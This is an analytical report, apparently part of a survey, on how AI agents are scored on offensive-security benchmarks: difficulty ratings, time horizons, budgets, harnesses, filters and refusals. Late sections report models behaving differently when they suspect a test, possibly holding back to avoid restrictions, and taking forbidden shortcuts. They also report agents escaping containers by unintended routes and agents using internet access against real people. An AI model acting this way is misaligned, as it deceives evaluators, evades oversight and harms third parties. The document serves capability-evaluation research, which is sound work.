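To see how much luck affects a score, they ran GPT-5.4 through the whole benchmark five more times, again with the triggering input. On Linux, it solved 8 to 13 of the 25 tasks in each run and 21 at least once. On Windows, it solved 3 to 6 of the 20 tasks in each run and only 7 at least once. Luck therefore explains many of its Linux failures, but it failed 13 of the Windows tasks in every run.

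## How difficulty is rated

A model may solve 80% of a benchmark because it is a skilled attacker or because the benchmark is easy. Difficulty has no natural unit, so testers usually measure it by people: how long a task takes them, how many succeed, what someone would pay them, or how many years of experience they need. These measures often give conflicting ratings, and models don't always struggle with the same tasks as people.

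### Expert estimates

The simplest method is to ask an expert. One expert rated the difficulty of each of the 18 container escape tasks in SandboxEscapeBench from 1 to 5. For these ratings, Marchand and colleagues assume that the person attempting the task is a security professional who already knows about container escapes and can look things up online more easily than the agents could.

Level 1 covers obvious configuration errors, and level 2 covers well-known techniques that need little exploration. Level 3 requires knowing about a particular vulnerability or working through several steps. Level 4 covers complex published flaws that take research or several phases to exploit, and level 5 covers kernel exploits and sophisticated runtime flaws that require a deep understanding of the system.

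The researchers also list an estimated time for each task, and the times do not always match the levels.

| Level | Tasks | Estimated time for a professional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes for all three |
| 2 | 3 | About 10 minutes for two, 20–30 minutes for one |
| 3 | 7 | About 30 minutes for two, 30–60 minutes for two, 1–2 hours for three |
| 4 | 2 | 30–60 minutes for one, about an hour for the other |
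| 5 | 3 | 1–2 hours for all three |

Three level 3 tasks have the same time estimate as every level 5 task, and both level 4 tasks have estimates at or below the bottom of that range. The expert seems to have rated specialised knowledge as well as time, which is sensible but means that the levels cannot be converted into hours.

### How far experts agree

Two more experts rated the 18 tasks using the same descriptions, without seeing the original ratings. Marchand and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.816 across the three sets of ratings. This statistic measures agreement between raters and is 1 when they agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

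Suppose two experts label five puzzles "easy" or "hard". They agree that two are easy and two are hard but disagree on the fifth, so their disagreement rate is 20%. Between them, they have used each label five times. Two labels drawn at random from these ten would differ five times out of nine, or about 56% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.56, or about 0.64. This is lower than their 80% agreement because two people choosing between two labels will often agree by chance.

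When ratings are on a scale, large disagreements also lower alpha more than small ones. The SandboxEscapeBench experts mostly differed by one level and never by more than two. Alpha could therefore be above 0.8, which researchers usually consider reliable, even though each pair of experts gave the same level to only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks.

The three experts agreed most about the easy tasks, and all put the same three at level 1. They agreed on only one of the five tasks that the original expert put at level 4 or 5. The other two experts both put one of the original expert's two level 4 tasks at level 3. Using the majority rating would have changed the tasks in level 4 and the scores for that level.

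A high alpha also doesn't show that the experts are right, because they may have learned the same ideas about what makes an exploit hard and overestimated the difficulty of the same tasks.

### Competition times and pass rates

*Cybench* rates difficulty by first-solve time rather than by opinion. First-solve time is how long the fastest team in the original competition took to solve the puzzle, such as two hours for "Were Pickle Phreaks Revenge". It takes no extra work to collect once the competition is over, and it is more precise than a five-point scale.

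Peters (2025) acknowledges in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* that first-solve time reflects the fastest team rather than a typical expert. Teams can also divide the work. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* adds that teams choose which puzzles to attempt first, perhaps based on the points on offer or their members' specialities. An easy puzzle that nobody opens for three hours will therefore have a first-solve time of more than three hours. The time may also include waiting for a long calculation to finish. Because different competitions attract different teams, the same first-solve time may not indicate the same difficulty across competitions, and *Cybench* combines tasks from four of them.

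Pass rates count everyone who attempts a challenge, not just the fastest solver. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 17 published flaws from platforms where security practitioners train, with pass rates from 30% to 86%. But a pass rate depends on who tries. A famous flaw may attract many beginners, while only confident specialists attempt an obscure one, so the obscure flaw can look easier than it is. Pass rates also don't measure how long people took.

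These pass rates apply to each flaw on its own. *PACEbench* has 15 more tasks in which the agent must work out which machines are vulnerable, use one machine to reach another, or get past a firewall that filters web traffic. None of the seven models in the original test got past a firewall. So a flaw that most practitioners can exploit may still be too hard for an agent to exploit when a defence protects it.

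### RAND's comparison of people and agents

People's failures can also be a poor guide to what agents will find hard. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reran capture-the-flag challenges from an earlier human study by RAND, an American research organisation. The participants included novices and technically skilled people, some with a background in security. They had eight hours and could consult chatbots that used the best models of August 2025, but they almost never solved the harder challenges.

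In the rerun, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real security knowledge and intervened only when a process froze.

The harder challenges looked close to impossible from the human results, but the agents solved them in less than an hour. Not all the participants were specialists, however, and an experienced attacker might have found the same challenges routine. The rerun also replaced older models with newer ones and chatbots with an agent that could issue commands itself, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

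At least one of the times may also be too short, because Sperisen and colleagues saw a model save time and money by building on another model's earlier progress against the target.

### Market prices

Many companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their software. BountyBench, a benchmark from 2025, uses flaws that earned awards of $10 to $30,485. Because companies actually paid these amounts, they are more concrete than an expert's opinion.

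Bug bounties mostly reflect how much harm a flaw could do and how much the company can afford to pay, rather than how hard the flaw is to find or exploit. A missing password check on a payment system might take ten minutes to find and earn thousands of dollars, while a subtle memory error in a little-used program earns almost nothing. When a model exploits a flaw with a $30,000 bounty, the result is valuable to the company but was not necessarily difficult to achieve.

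Google's $10,000 reward for V8 exploits is closer to a payment for skill, because it also covers flaws that are already public. But Google pays the same for easy and hard exploits, so the reward can't be used to rank flaws by difficulty. Google also pays only the first claimant, so a researcher risks working for weeks and earning nothing.

### Years of experience

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI sorts 70 tasks into four bands by who could normally solve them. The 18 "technical non-expert" tasks suit someone like a data analyst, who has technical skills but knows little about security. The 25 apprentice tasks correspond to roughly one to three years of security experience, the 19 practitioner tasks to three to ten years, and the eight expert tasks to more than ten.

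Policymakers can understand these bands without knowing what a kernel exploit is. The bands also allow finer comparisons than a total score. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, performed about as well in every band as the leading models released four months earlier, so it had caught up with them on hard tasks as well as easy ones. Progress has been fast. Marchand and colleagues cite AISI figures showing that success on apprentice tasks rose from under 10% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, the year a model first completed an expert task.

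Years of experience are a rough measure of skill. Someone who has tested web applications for 15 years may never have written a kernel exploit, while a student who has spent two years mostly writing them may be good at it. The expert band has only eight tasks, so solving one more raises the success rate by 12.5 percentage points.

### Scoring the parts of a challenge

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, developed a scoring system called SOLVE to make expert judgement more consistent. The judge answers questions about four components of a challenge instead of choosing one label for the whole challenge. Formulas then turn the answers into a score from 0 to 10 for each component.

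| Component | What the judge considers |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | How readable, complex and long the code is, and how much of it an attacker can reach |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaws are, how many types there are, and how widely the relevant code is spread |
| Exploit development | How complicated the exploit is, how many techniques it needs, and how hard it is to deliver to the target |
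| Expert knowledge | How much the task requires from specialised fields such as cryptography |

Another formula combines the four scores into a total that stays close to the highest one. The thumbnail program has short, readable code and a simple missing check, so a judge might give it 2 for both code analysis and discovery. The judge might give it 7 for exploit development, because of the randomised addresses, and 4 for expert knowledge. The average of 3.75 would make the challenge "easy" on SOLVE's scale, but the SOLVE total would be around 7, which is "hard" and typically calls for an expert researcher. The higher rating is more realistic, because an attacker who can do the easy parts still has to do the hard one.

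The score applies to the whole challenge, not just the flaw, because the same flaw becomes easier to exploit if the tester supplies the source code, turns off a defence or gives a hint. A V8 flaw could therefore have one score in *ExploitBench*, where the agent receives the patch, and another in *ExploitGym*, where it receives an input that triggers the flaw.

Irregular tested the system by scoring 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. With the competition results on logarithmic scales, the SOLVE scores explained 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72% of the variation in first-solve times. These are strong results, since the two competition measures explained only 88% of the variation in each other.

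But Irregular also chose the 16 challenges, and it reports some clear outliers. It considers SOLVE about as good a predictor as the competition organisers' simple labels, such as "beginner" or "hard". SOLVE's main advantage over a label is that it identifies which part of the challenge is difficult.

A judge has to know the flaw and the intended solution before scoring a task, so scoring takes time and the system can't rate searches for unknown flaws. Different judges may also give different scores. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* (2026) extends the system to gathering intelligence, avoiding detection, deceiving people and planning an attack. SOLVE+ still produces a total score, but Irregular warns that the total may mislead and recommends looking at the separate scores. For example, two attacks might both score 8, one because it requires tricking an employee and the other because it requires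 a kernel exploit, and a model could be good at the first and useless at the second.

### How a time horizon works

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. It combines results from many tasks into one figure. The research non-profit METR developed the method for software tasks, and others have applied it to hacking.

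The analyst needs a human time for each task and a record of whether the model solved it. A logistic curve then describes how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))**

Here, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The analyst chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the model's record most likely.

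Suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of three lengths, and solves nine of those that take people 15 minutes, five of those that take an hour and one of those that take four hours. The curve that fits these results has *h* = 60 minutes and *β* ≈ 1.1. With that slope, halving the length of a task triples the odds of success, from 1:1 at an hour to 3:1 at half an hour and 9:1 at 15 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4:1, which the model reaches on tasks of about 25 minutes. Its 50% horizon is therefore an hour and its 80% horizon about 25 minutes, so comparing one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon makes no sense.

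The horizon also depends heavily on the human completion times. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, reports that the best models in June 2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes across five benchmarks. A later study by Lyptus Research, which involved ten professional security experts, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

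Going from six minutes to three hours takes almost five doublings. Peters estimated that the horizon was doubling about every five months, so this should have taken around two years. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, eight months after his results. Progress may have sped up, but differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Peters based many of his human times on the fastest teams' first solves, and he thinks this may have made his horizons too short.

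Errors in human times affect doubling times less than they affect horizons. If every human time were four times too short, every horizon would be too, but the time between doublings would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the size of the errors varied with task length.

### Doubling times in hacking tasks

Lyptus Research found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI found a similar acceleration with its own tasks. In November 2025, it estimated a doubling time of eight months at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, its estimate at 80% success was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, the horizon would almost triple at the eight-month rate and grow almost sixfold at the 4.7-month rate.

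AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It gave each model 2.5 million tokens per task. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. AISI's estimate that this horizon doubles every 4.7 months is based on only a few models, but leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results for software tasks.

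Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either AISI trend predicted. It is hard to tell how much better, because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Estimating a horizon requires seeing where a model starts to fail. If the model in the earlier example had solved all 30 tasks, horizons of 20 hours and 200 hours would both fit its record.

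Without the token limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate horizons. The horizons for the strongest models are therefore estimates of what they can do with a small token budget, and AISI says they understate what the models could do with a larger one.

Simulated networks offer longer tasks. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described a harder network, with stronger security and no planted route through it. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Results from a single network aren't enough to estimate a doubling time, which requires many tasks of different lengths.

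### When people and models find different things hard

All these measures except market prices assume that tasks hard for people are also hard for models. This is partly true. In SandboxEscapeBench, most models did worse as the difficulty level rose from 1 to 3. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) compares the agent CAI with human experts on 54 capture-the-flag challenges. CAI was 799 times faster on the "very easy" ones, but its advantage almost disappeared at the higher difficulties.

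The type of task also mattered a great deal. CAI was 938 times faster than people in forensics, which means reconstructing events from the traces left on a computer. The paper attributes advantages like this to pattern recognition and systematic searching. An agent can test hundreds of possibilities without getting tired or careless, so a task that takes a person all day because it is repetitive may be easy for an agent, while one that takes just as long because it requires an unusual idea may not be. Measuring difficulty by time horizon counts both tasks as equally hard.

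Estimated human times can be poor predictors of results on individual tasks, as the container tasks show. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 could solve three level 3 tasks, two of which have an estimated human time of one to two hours, but one of the four tasks they never solved has an estimate of only about 30 minutes. The small model GPT-5 nano failed two of the three level 1 tasks in every run but solved one level 2 task every time.

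Memorization may explain some of these results. A person may need an hour or more to research an old kernel flaw and adapt a published exploit, but a model may have learned the exploit in training. One level 5 task uses a kernel flaw published in 2017. GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview solved it in every run, although the two GPT models failed both level 4 tasks.

Yet a published exploit doesn't guarantee success. The same two GPT models never solved a level 3 task that uses a kernel flaw from 2016, although that flaw also has a public exploit. The exploit depends on precise timing, so knowing the technique may not be enough. Mythos Preview solved the task in three of five runs.

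A difficulty ranking based on which tasks models fail can soon need revising, because some obstacles that stop one generation of models barely slow the next. None of the nine models in the original SandboxEscapeBench experiments solved the task based on a runtime flaw from 2024. Each of the four newer models solved it in at least four of five runs, although they also had a higher token limit. In *ExploitBench*, V8 compiler flaws defeated every public model but not Mythos Preview.

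Irregular accepts that how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for models may diverge further. Testers could instead rate tasks by how many models solve them. Those ratings might better predict the next model's results, but they would change as models improved, and a government could not use them to judge how much human expertise a model could replace.

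## How information, budget, tools and refusals change the score

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 31 of the 45 kernel tasks in KEX-bench when it received an input that triggered each flaw, and 15 when it did not. The flaws and checkers were the same both times. A model's score therefore also depends on what the tester tells it, how much time and how many attempts it gets, what software surrounds it, and whether it attempts the task at all.

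### Separating finding from exploiting

When an agent fails an exploit task, a tester can't tell from the score whether it failed to reach the flaw or failed to exploit it. The tester can investigate by running the task with and without giving the agent an input that triggers the flaw. If the agent succeeds only with the input, reaching the flaw was probably the obstacle. If it fails both times, it could not exploit the flaw even when given a way to reach it.

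Jang and colleagues made this comparison in KEX-bench. They also counted how often each agent crashed the kernel or caused another confirmed fault without the input. The table shows the results for three models, each run in its maker's harness.

| Model | Platform | Caused a fault without the input | Solved without the input | Solved with the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Linux (25 tasks) | 21 | 14 | 23 |
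| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Linux (25 tasks) | 15 | 7 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | Linux (25 tasks) | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Windows (20 tasks) | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Windows (20 tasks) | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Windows (20 tasks) | 5 | 1 | 7 |

On Linux, Opus 4.6 usually reached the flaw by itself but often could not build the required primitive. On Windows, it caused a crash on only five of the 20 tasks, so most attempts failed before exploitation.

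The triggering input also helps with exploitation, so comparing scores with and without it does not cleanly isolate the difficulty of reaching the flaw. On Linux, Opus 4.6 solved nine more tasks with the input. Without it, the model had failed to cause a fault on only four tasks, so on at least five it had already reached the flaw but succeeded only when given the input. Luck may explain some of these, since each result comes from a single run. But Jang and colleagues point out that an input can also reveal which object in memory is involved or the order in which events have to happen, and an exploit needs that information too.

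Even without the input, the agents had a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so the lower score of 15 doesn't measure how well Opus 4.6 would find unreported flaws.

Marchand and colleagues tried something similar with container escapes by giving GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 a hint that named the weakness. The hint helped both models a lot in the first 100,000 tokens of a run. With larger budgets, it still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks, but GPT-5 did about as well without it.

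Marchand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 learns useful things about its surroundings while it searches, and that a hint makes it stop searching too soon. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 finds the weakness anyway if it has enough time, so a hint only saves it the search. Either way, a test with a small budget would have made both models look bad at finding weaknesses, when one of them mainly needed more time.

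### What a larger budget buys

In the container tasks, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. For example, if a model solved 20% of tasks with 100,000 tokens and 30% with 200,000, it would need about 400,000 to reach 40% and 800,000 to reach 50%.

The smooth trend averages over tasks that behave quite differently. On one task involving an excessive permission, the successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens, as if the agent had to do a minimum amount of work. On another, the successful runs ranged from short to very long, which suggests that the agent needed the right idea and could find it at any point. An attacker with a fixed token budget would do better with one long attempt at the first task and several short attempts at the second.

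An agent that stops slightly too early will score zero on a task it could nearly always solve with a little more time. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn that failing every run at one budget does not rule out success at a larger one. Most successful runs in their original experiments took fewer than 25 messages, but more than a tenth of the successes by GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 took over 100. Many runs cost only about $1, so a determined attacker could easily afford to continue.

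When the researchers raised the token budget to 100 million for newer models, success on easy tasks followed the trend up to 100%. Success on harder tasks levelled off, but the crashes described earlier make it impossible to tell whether the models had reached the limit of their ability.

In *ExploitGym*, the usual two-hour limit cut off Claude Mythos Preview on 24% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%, so Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 up to six hours per task. Opus 4.6 got nearly all of its roughly 15 successes in the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview was still exploiting new flaws well after two hours, with no clear sign of levelling off.

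The two-hour score is therefore a fair measure of Opus 4.6's capability, but it understates Mythos Preview's, and so also the gap between them, which was already tenfold at two hours. Researchers who test only with short time limits may miss much of the progress from one model to the next, because some of that progress is in the ability to use long runs productively.

Jang and colleagues doubled the limit from 300 to 600 tool calls on five Windows tasks that GPT-5.4 had failed after a lot of effort. The model solved one of them, on call 317, and failed the other four. The researchers also told the model to persist and had the harness continue the run automatically, so the one success may not be due to the higher limit.

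### Limiting turns, time or money

Testers have to stop a run at some point, and the choice of limit can favour one model over another. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley limit the number of turns so that a slow provider doesn't count against a model, and they reject a spending limit because it would penalise expensive models.

Their own results show how much a provider's speed can matter. In runs that reached the flawed code, Gemini 3.1 Pro took an average of 144 turns to get there and GLM-5.1 took 141. But Gemini 3.1 Pro needed nearly four hours on average, and GLM-5.1 about half an hour. Gemini's times varied enormously, so some very slow runs must have raised its average. A two-hour limit would have ended those runs before the agent reached the flawed code.

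Lee and Brumley also criticise the two-hour limit in *ExploitGym*, where the number of turns differed about eightfold between models. That difference exaggerates the problem, because Claude Opus 4.7, which took the fewest turns (an average of 54 model calls per task), usually gave up long before the limit. Average calls divided by average time ranged from about 2.1 per minute for GLM-5.1, the slowest model, to 5.4 for GPT-5.5, the fastest. Speeds therefore differed less than threefold, which could still affect a close comparison.

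A limit on turns also biases comparisons, because models do different amounts of work per turn. Lee and Brumley found that the amount of text models produced per turn varied about threefold. A model that reasons at length before each command uses more computation over 300 turns than one that acts quickly. Under the same limit, the average cost of a run ranged from less than $1 to $204.

Attackers have limited money and time but can take as many turns as they like, so a cost limit is better for judging what an attacker could afford. A turn limit is better for comparing how well models reason. A token limit, as in the container tasks, is unaffected by slow service but counts cheap and expensive tokens equally. Marchand and colleagues plot success against both tokens and cost, so readers can use either measure.

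### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Agents behave somewhat randomly, so a model may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts, so pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt.

If a model had the same chance *p* of solving every task, and each attempt were independent, then:

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

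When some tasks are harder than others, repeated runs solve fewer different tasks than the average success rate would suggest, as in the KEX-bench runs by Jang and colleagues. With triggering inputs, GPT-5.4 solved 10, 10, 8, 10 and 13 of the 25 Linux tasks in five runs, an average of 40.8%. If every task had been equally hard, the chance of failing a given task in all five runs would have been 0.592^5, or about 7%, so the model should have solved about 93% of the tasks at least once, or 23 of the 25. It solved 21, or 84%.

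The shortfall suggests that some tasks were harder than others, since extra attempts don't help on tasks the model always solves and help little on tasks it almost never solves. But a gap of two tasks is weak evidence, because even if the tasks were equally hard, the model would solve 21 or fewer about one time in ten.

The Windows results leave much less doubt that the tasks differ in difficulty. GPT-5.4 solved an average of 24% of the 20 tasks per run. If the tasks were equally hard, it should have solved about 15 of them at least once in five runs, but it solved only seven. It succeeded in 24 of 35 attempts (69%) on those seven and failed all 65 attempts on the other 13, so almost none of the tasks had a success rate near the 24% average.

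The uneven difficulty also makes the average less certain. Jang and colleagues give the Windows average a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 31% for reruns of the same 20 tasks. The interval widens to 9% to 41% when they also allow for a different selection of similar tasks. More runs would narrow the first interval, but narrowing the second much would require more tasks. This weakness is common in exploit benchmarks, many of which have few tasks because each takes so long to build.

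The relevant k depends on the attacker. Pass@5 or pass@100 matters for an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed, and pass@1 for one who gets a single chance before an alarm goes off. A company could truthfully report GPT-5.4's result on the Linux tasks as either 41% or 84%, depending on k, so a score is of little use unless k is stated.

### What zero successes can rule out

GPT-5 never solved any of the five hardest container tasks in five runs each, a total of 25 failures. It would be easy to conclude that the model cannot do them. A 95% Wilson interval, the kind that Marchand and colleagues use, gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. When there are no successes in *n* runs, the upper end is:

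**z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96**

If all 25 runs fail, the upper end of the confidence interval for the success rate is 3.84 / 28.84, or about 13%. A model with a 13% success rate would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, so 25 failures in a row do not show that a model is harmless in the hands of a persistent attacker. The tester would need about 380 consecutive failures to bring the upper end down to 1%.

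Combining the five tasks in this way assumes that all 25 runs had the same chance of success, and the KEX-bench results show how wrong that can be. The 13% limit applies at best to the average across the tasks. For example, GPT-5 might have a 40% chance of solving one task and no chance of solving the other four. Its average would be 8%, and it would still fail all five runs of the first task about 8% of the time.

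A company that ran the software affected by that first task would learn little from the model's average across all five tasks, and the average would be even less informative about weaknesses outside the benchmark.

### The same model in different harnesses

Lee and Brumley tested every model in *ExploitBench* with and without coaching. In the coached runs, the harness sent the agent a message if it had not submitted anything for 50 turns, when it had used 75% of its turns, or when it stopped before the turn limit. The messages were requests to submit what it had, concentrate on the best result still within reach, or continue, and they contained no technical help.

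The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model used to gain at least one primitive inside V8's sandbox (tier 3 on the benchmark's scale).

| Model | Flaws without coaching | Flaws with coaching | Cost per run without coaching | Cost per run with coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 | $204 | $299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 | $51 | $67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 | $30 | $46 |
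| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 | $5 | $7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 | $28 | $20 |

GPT-5.5 gained the most, and since the messages contained no information about the flaws, its first score must have understated its capability. The improvement did not extend to the harder tiers, as GPT-5.5 got beyond the sandbox on two flaws without coaching and one with it. With coaching, Mythos Preview got beyond the sandbox on six more flaws but achieved code execution on two fewer. Small changes like these could easily be due to chance, because the coached and uncoached results come from separate sets of three runs.

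Gemini 3.1 Pro's score halved with coaching, but coaching may not have made it worse at exploitation. Connections to the model failed about three times as often in the coached runs, which ended many of them early. The model also reached the relevant code for only 29 flaws, down from 40, and that step depends mostly on reading the patch. The lower average cost also fits shorter runs.

Lee and Brumley then ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It built tier 3 primitives on 20 flaws, almost as many as with coaching, and cost $10 per run instead of $51. An estimate of an attack's cost can therefore be wrong by a factor of five because the tester used a different harness. They conclude that Codex mainly saves time and money, since it added code execution on only one flaw.

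The harness can make a larger difference in other tests. Jang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in OpenCode, a coding tool that works with models from several companies, with the same prompt, tools for working on the target and limit on tool calls. When given triggering inputs, the model solved 19 of the 25 Linux tasks in Claude Code and 10 in OpenCode. That nine-task gap is larger than the four-task gap between Sonnet 4.6 and the more capable Opus 4.6, which solved 23 in Claude Code.

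On the ten tasks that the model solved only in Claude Code, it made about twice as many tool calls in OpenCode and ran more than three times as many trial programs. In OpenCode, it submitted something to the final checker on only five of those tasks and used up its calls on six. Jang and colleagues think that OpenCode was worse at turning the results of each trial into the next useful step, although they did not test this directly. On Windows, the model succeeded five times in Claude Code and six times in OpenCode, so neither harness is better for every task.

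The tools in the harness also affect scores. Wang and colleagues gave agents no specialised exploitation software, and say that adding some might raise their scores. Internet access is harder to decide on, because real attackers have it but it lets an agent act outside the test. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute gave its agents internet access to match an attacker's tools, then tightened its controls after some agents used it to act against real people. Scores from before and after that change may not be comparable on tasks that reward looking things up.

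### Refusals, filters and giving up

A score of zero can also mean that the agent never seriously tried. AI companies train models to refuse some harmful requests, and many also run separate filters that block requests or answers. An agent may also decide that a task is hopeless and stop.

In Wang and colleagues' main *ExploitGym* experiment, which ran without filters, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws. When they tested it with OpenAI's default filters on, it made no progress on any. The filters blocked the agent before it had used a single tool in 88.2% of cases. In the rest, it got through an average of 4.4 requests and was still exploring when the filters stopped it.

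The agent in this test used the ordinary prompt, so the filtered result is good evidence about people who ask openly for an exploit, but weaker evidence about attackers who disguise the request or split it into innocent-looking parts.

Switching off the filters does not remove refusals that a model learned in training. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 refused 36 times and GLM-5.1 refused 23 times. These refusals probably made little difference to the scores. GPT-5.4 exploited about 6% of the flaws it attempted, so at that rate the tasks it refused would have added only two or three successes.

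Counting refusals is a poor way to estimate how many successes an agent lost to them, because the agent may keep working after it refuses. Marchand and colleagues found that models could refuse in one message, carry on in the next and eventually solve the task. In the container tasks, GPT-5.2 refused at the outset on only four of the 18 tasks, but about 46% of its runs contained a refusal at some point. It often said it could not continue without proof of authorisation.

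Giving up was more common. GPT-5.2 stopped using its tools before it ran out of tokens in 92.3% of its failures, whereas Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 never did. These figures come from one run per task, and a language model classified the runs. The 92.3% matches 12 failures out of 13. GPT-5.2 typically stopped after 20 to 30 tool calls and declared the task impossible or beyond its abilities, even though the harness kept prompting it to continue.

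GPT-5.2 might not have scored much higher if it had persisted. Some of its judgments may have been correct, and persistence alone achieves little. Haiku 4.5 worked until its tokens ran out and still had a lower overall success rate than GPT-5.2.

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley infer that the public models lacked reasoning ability rather than time, because most failed runs did not use all 300 turns. But a model that gives up too soon would also leave turns unused. Opus 4.7 built primitives on 12 flaws with or without coaching from the harness, which supports Lee and Brumley's inference. Coaching raised GPT-5.5's count from 13 to 22, so some of its failures without coaching came from stopping too soon or not submitting its work.

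The right test conditions depend on the question. A company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know the most it can do, because someone might get around the filters or steal the model. It should test with the filters off, in the best harness available, with a large budget. A company worried about what an ordinary customer could do with the released version should test that version with its filters on. If anyone can download the model, the unfiltered result applies in both cases, since users can run it without the developer's filters.

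### When a model suspects a test

Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) reports that models often recognise when they are being tested, guess at the test's purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response. Testers can look for such suspicions in a model's written reasoning, but this may become less reliable. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

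It is unclear how much such suspicions change a model's behavior. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect. Correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The models seemed to respond to the tester's apparent wishes.

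In an informal experiment by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same added line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The line also hints at what the test measures, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. peralice calls the findings very tentative.

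Both experiments concern how models choose to behave, not how well they can exploit a flaw. Most exploit tasks are also openly presented as tests. The prompt in the container tasks, for example, describes the work as an escape game. A model may be more willing to attack a target it believes is part of a game, so its score would overstate what it would do if a criminal asked for the same thing. It may also hold back because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions, so its score would understate its skill. A captured flag proves that the agent could get it under the test conditions, but a failure does not rule out that the model was capable of more.

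## When a captured flag is not a valid success

An agent that submits the right flag may have obtained it without exploiting the flaw the tester had in mind. Suppose the tester who built the thumbnail task forgot to change the server's default password. An agent that logs in with that password gets the same flag, and the same point, as one that uses the oversized picture to execute code.

### Two conditions for a valid test

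Marchand and colleagues designed their container escape tasks around two conditions from earlier work on agent benchmarks. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the skill under test. Outcome validity means that the checker reports a success if, and only if, the agent has completed the task.

Task validity and outcome validity can each fail in two ways. The forgotten password breaks task validity because an agent with no skill at exploitation can solve the task. A flaw that nobody could exploit also breaks it, because even the most skilled agent will fail. Outcome validity fails when a checker accepts a false claim or rejects a real success.

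A reference solution shows that a task can be solved, and exact flag matching catches false claims of success. Neither check rules out that an agent reached the flag by some route other than the intended exploit.

### Unintended routes out of a container

While Marchand and colleagues were developing SandboxEscapeBench, models found four such routes. Two used default login details, a password and a digital key, that the researchers' virtual-machine software had left in place. The model that used the key had learned in training that the key existed and where to download it. Both routes reached the host without exploiting any weakness in the container.

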